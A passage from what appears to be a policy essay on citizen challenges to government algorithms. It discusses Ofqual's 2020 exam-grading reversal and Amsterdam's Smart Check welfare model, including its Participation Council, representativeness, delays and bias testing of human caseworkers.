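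The exam-grading case shows how quickly a challenge can succeed once the harm is visible. After the pandemic forced schools to cancel exams in 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers proposed, based partly on each school's past results. In August the algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, and pupils at state schools suffered most. An individual appeal was a poor remedy for a strong student at a school with weak past results, because she objected to being judged by other people's grades. Students protested and threatened to sue, and within days the government went back to the teachers' grades.

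Pi and colleagues attribute the speed to a clear harm, an obvious culprit and a cheap, ready alternative. People who object before release usually have no clear harm to point to. In São Paulo, for example, consumer groups warned of future harms from facial recognition, and a court let the metro keep it. When the harm has not yet happened, the researchers suggest that challengers first gather evidence and secure procedural safeguards, then demand withdrawal.

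Some early challenges in the sample did succeed. New Zealand dropped a plan to predict which children were at risk of abuse after critics objected that the study treated the children like "lab rats". Missouri published its new rules for who qualified for state-funded care before using them. Legal aid groups and an audit found systematic errors, the state delayed the change, and fewer people lost their care than early projections had suggested. The Missouri critics could examine the actual rules, which most early objectors cannot do.

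### Is participation worth the trouble?

One complaint is that officials use participation as cover for decisions they have already made, and the Smart Check case gives this some support. The city consulted the Participation Council two years into the project, continued after the council told it to stop, and later presented the council's advice as a contribution to the design. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved, and thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system. Consultation can only change details if officials expect a refusal and plan to continue regardless.

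Removing age from the model took away one source of discrimination, and the council left a public record of its objection, which a panel controlled by the city would not have done. But neither fact shows that the council had any influence over whether to build the program. A city that wants honest advice on whether to build a program should ask for it before hiring developers, and should have to respond to it in writing before spending more.

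Critics also point out that the people who take part are seldom typical. Fifteen council members cannot speak for about 35,000 welfare recipients in Amsterdam. Even if the city had drawn them at random, the result of a vote among them could differ by 25 percentage points from a vote among all recipients. The ordinance instead reserved only a third of the seats for clients who represented only themselves and gave the rest to organisations. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) lets people who are neither clients nor their representatives join the new council, though clients and their organisations should keep at least six of up to twelve seats. The city expects this change to improve the advice, but it may also reduce clients' influence.

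How much this matters depends on what the council is for. If the city wants arguments, such as that age is an unfair sign of risk, their strength doesn't depend on how many people make them. If it wants to know how many recipients would accept a score in return for fewer home visits, it needs a survey, and 400 randomly chosen recipients would be enough to estimate the share to within about five percentage points. Neither the council nor a survey could have shown that the model wrongly flagged women more often, because that required testing the model.

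The objection about time is weaker in Amsterdam's case, where the Participation Council took about six months in a project that lasted more than four years. If the city had followed the council's advice in March 2022, it would have avoided paying for the pilot and another 20 months of work. The objection is stronger for urgent decisions. Ofqual had only a few months to replace the 2020 exams, and a long public debate could have left students without grades.

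Delay also has a drawback that supporters of a veto tend to overlook, because the old procedure stays in use. In Amsterdam, that procedure relied on caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others, according to the city's own test. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory too. If a city lets claimants stop a new program, it should also let them demand the same bias tests for the staff the program would have replaced.
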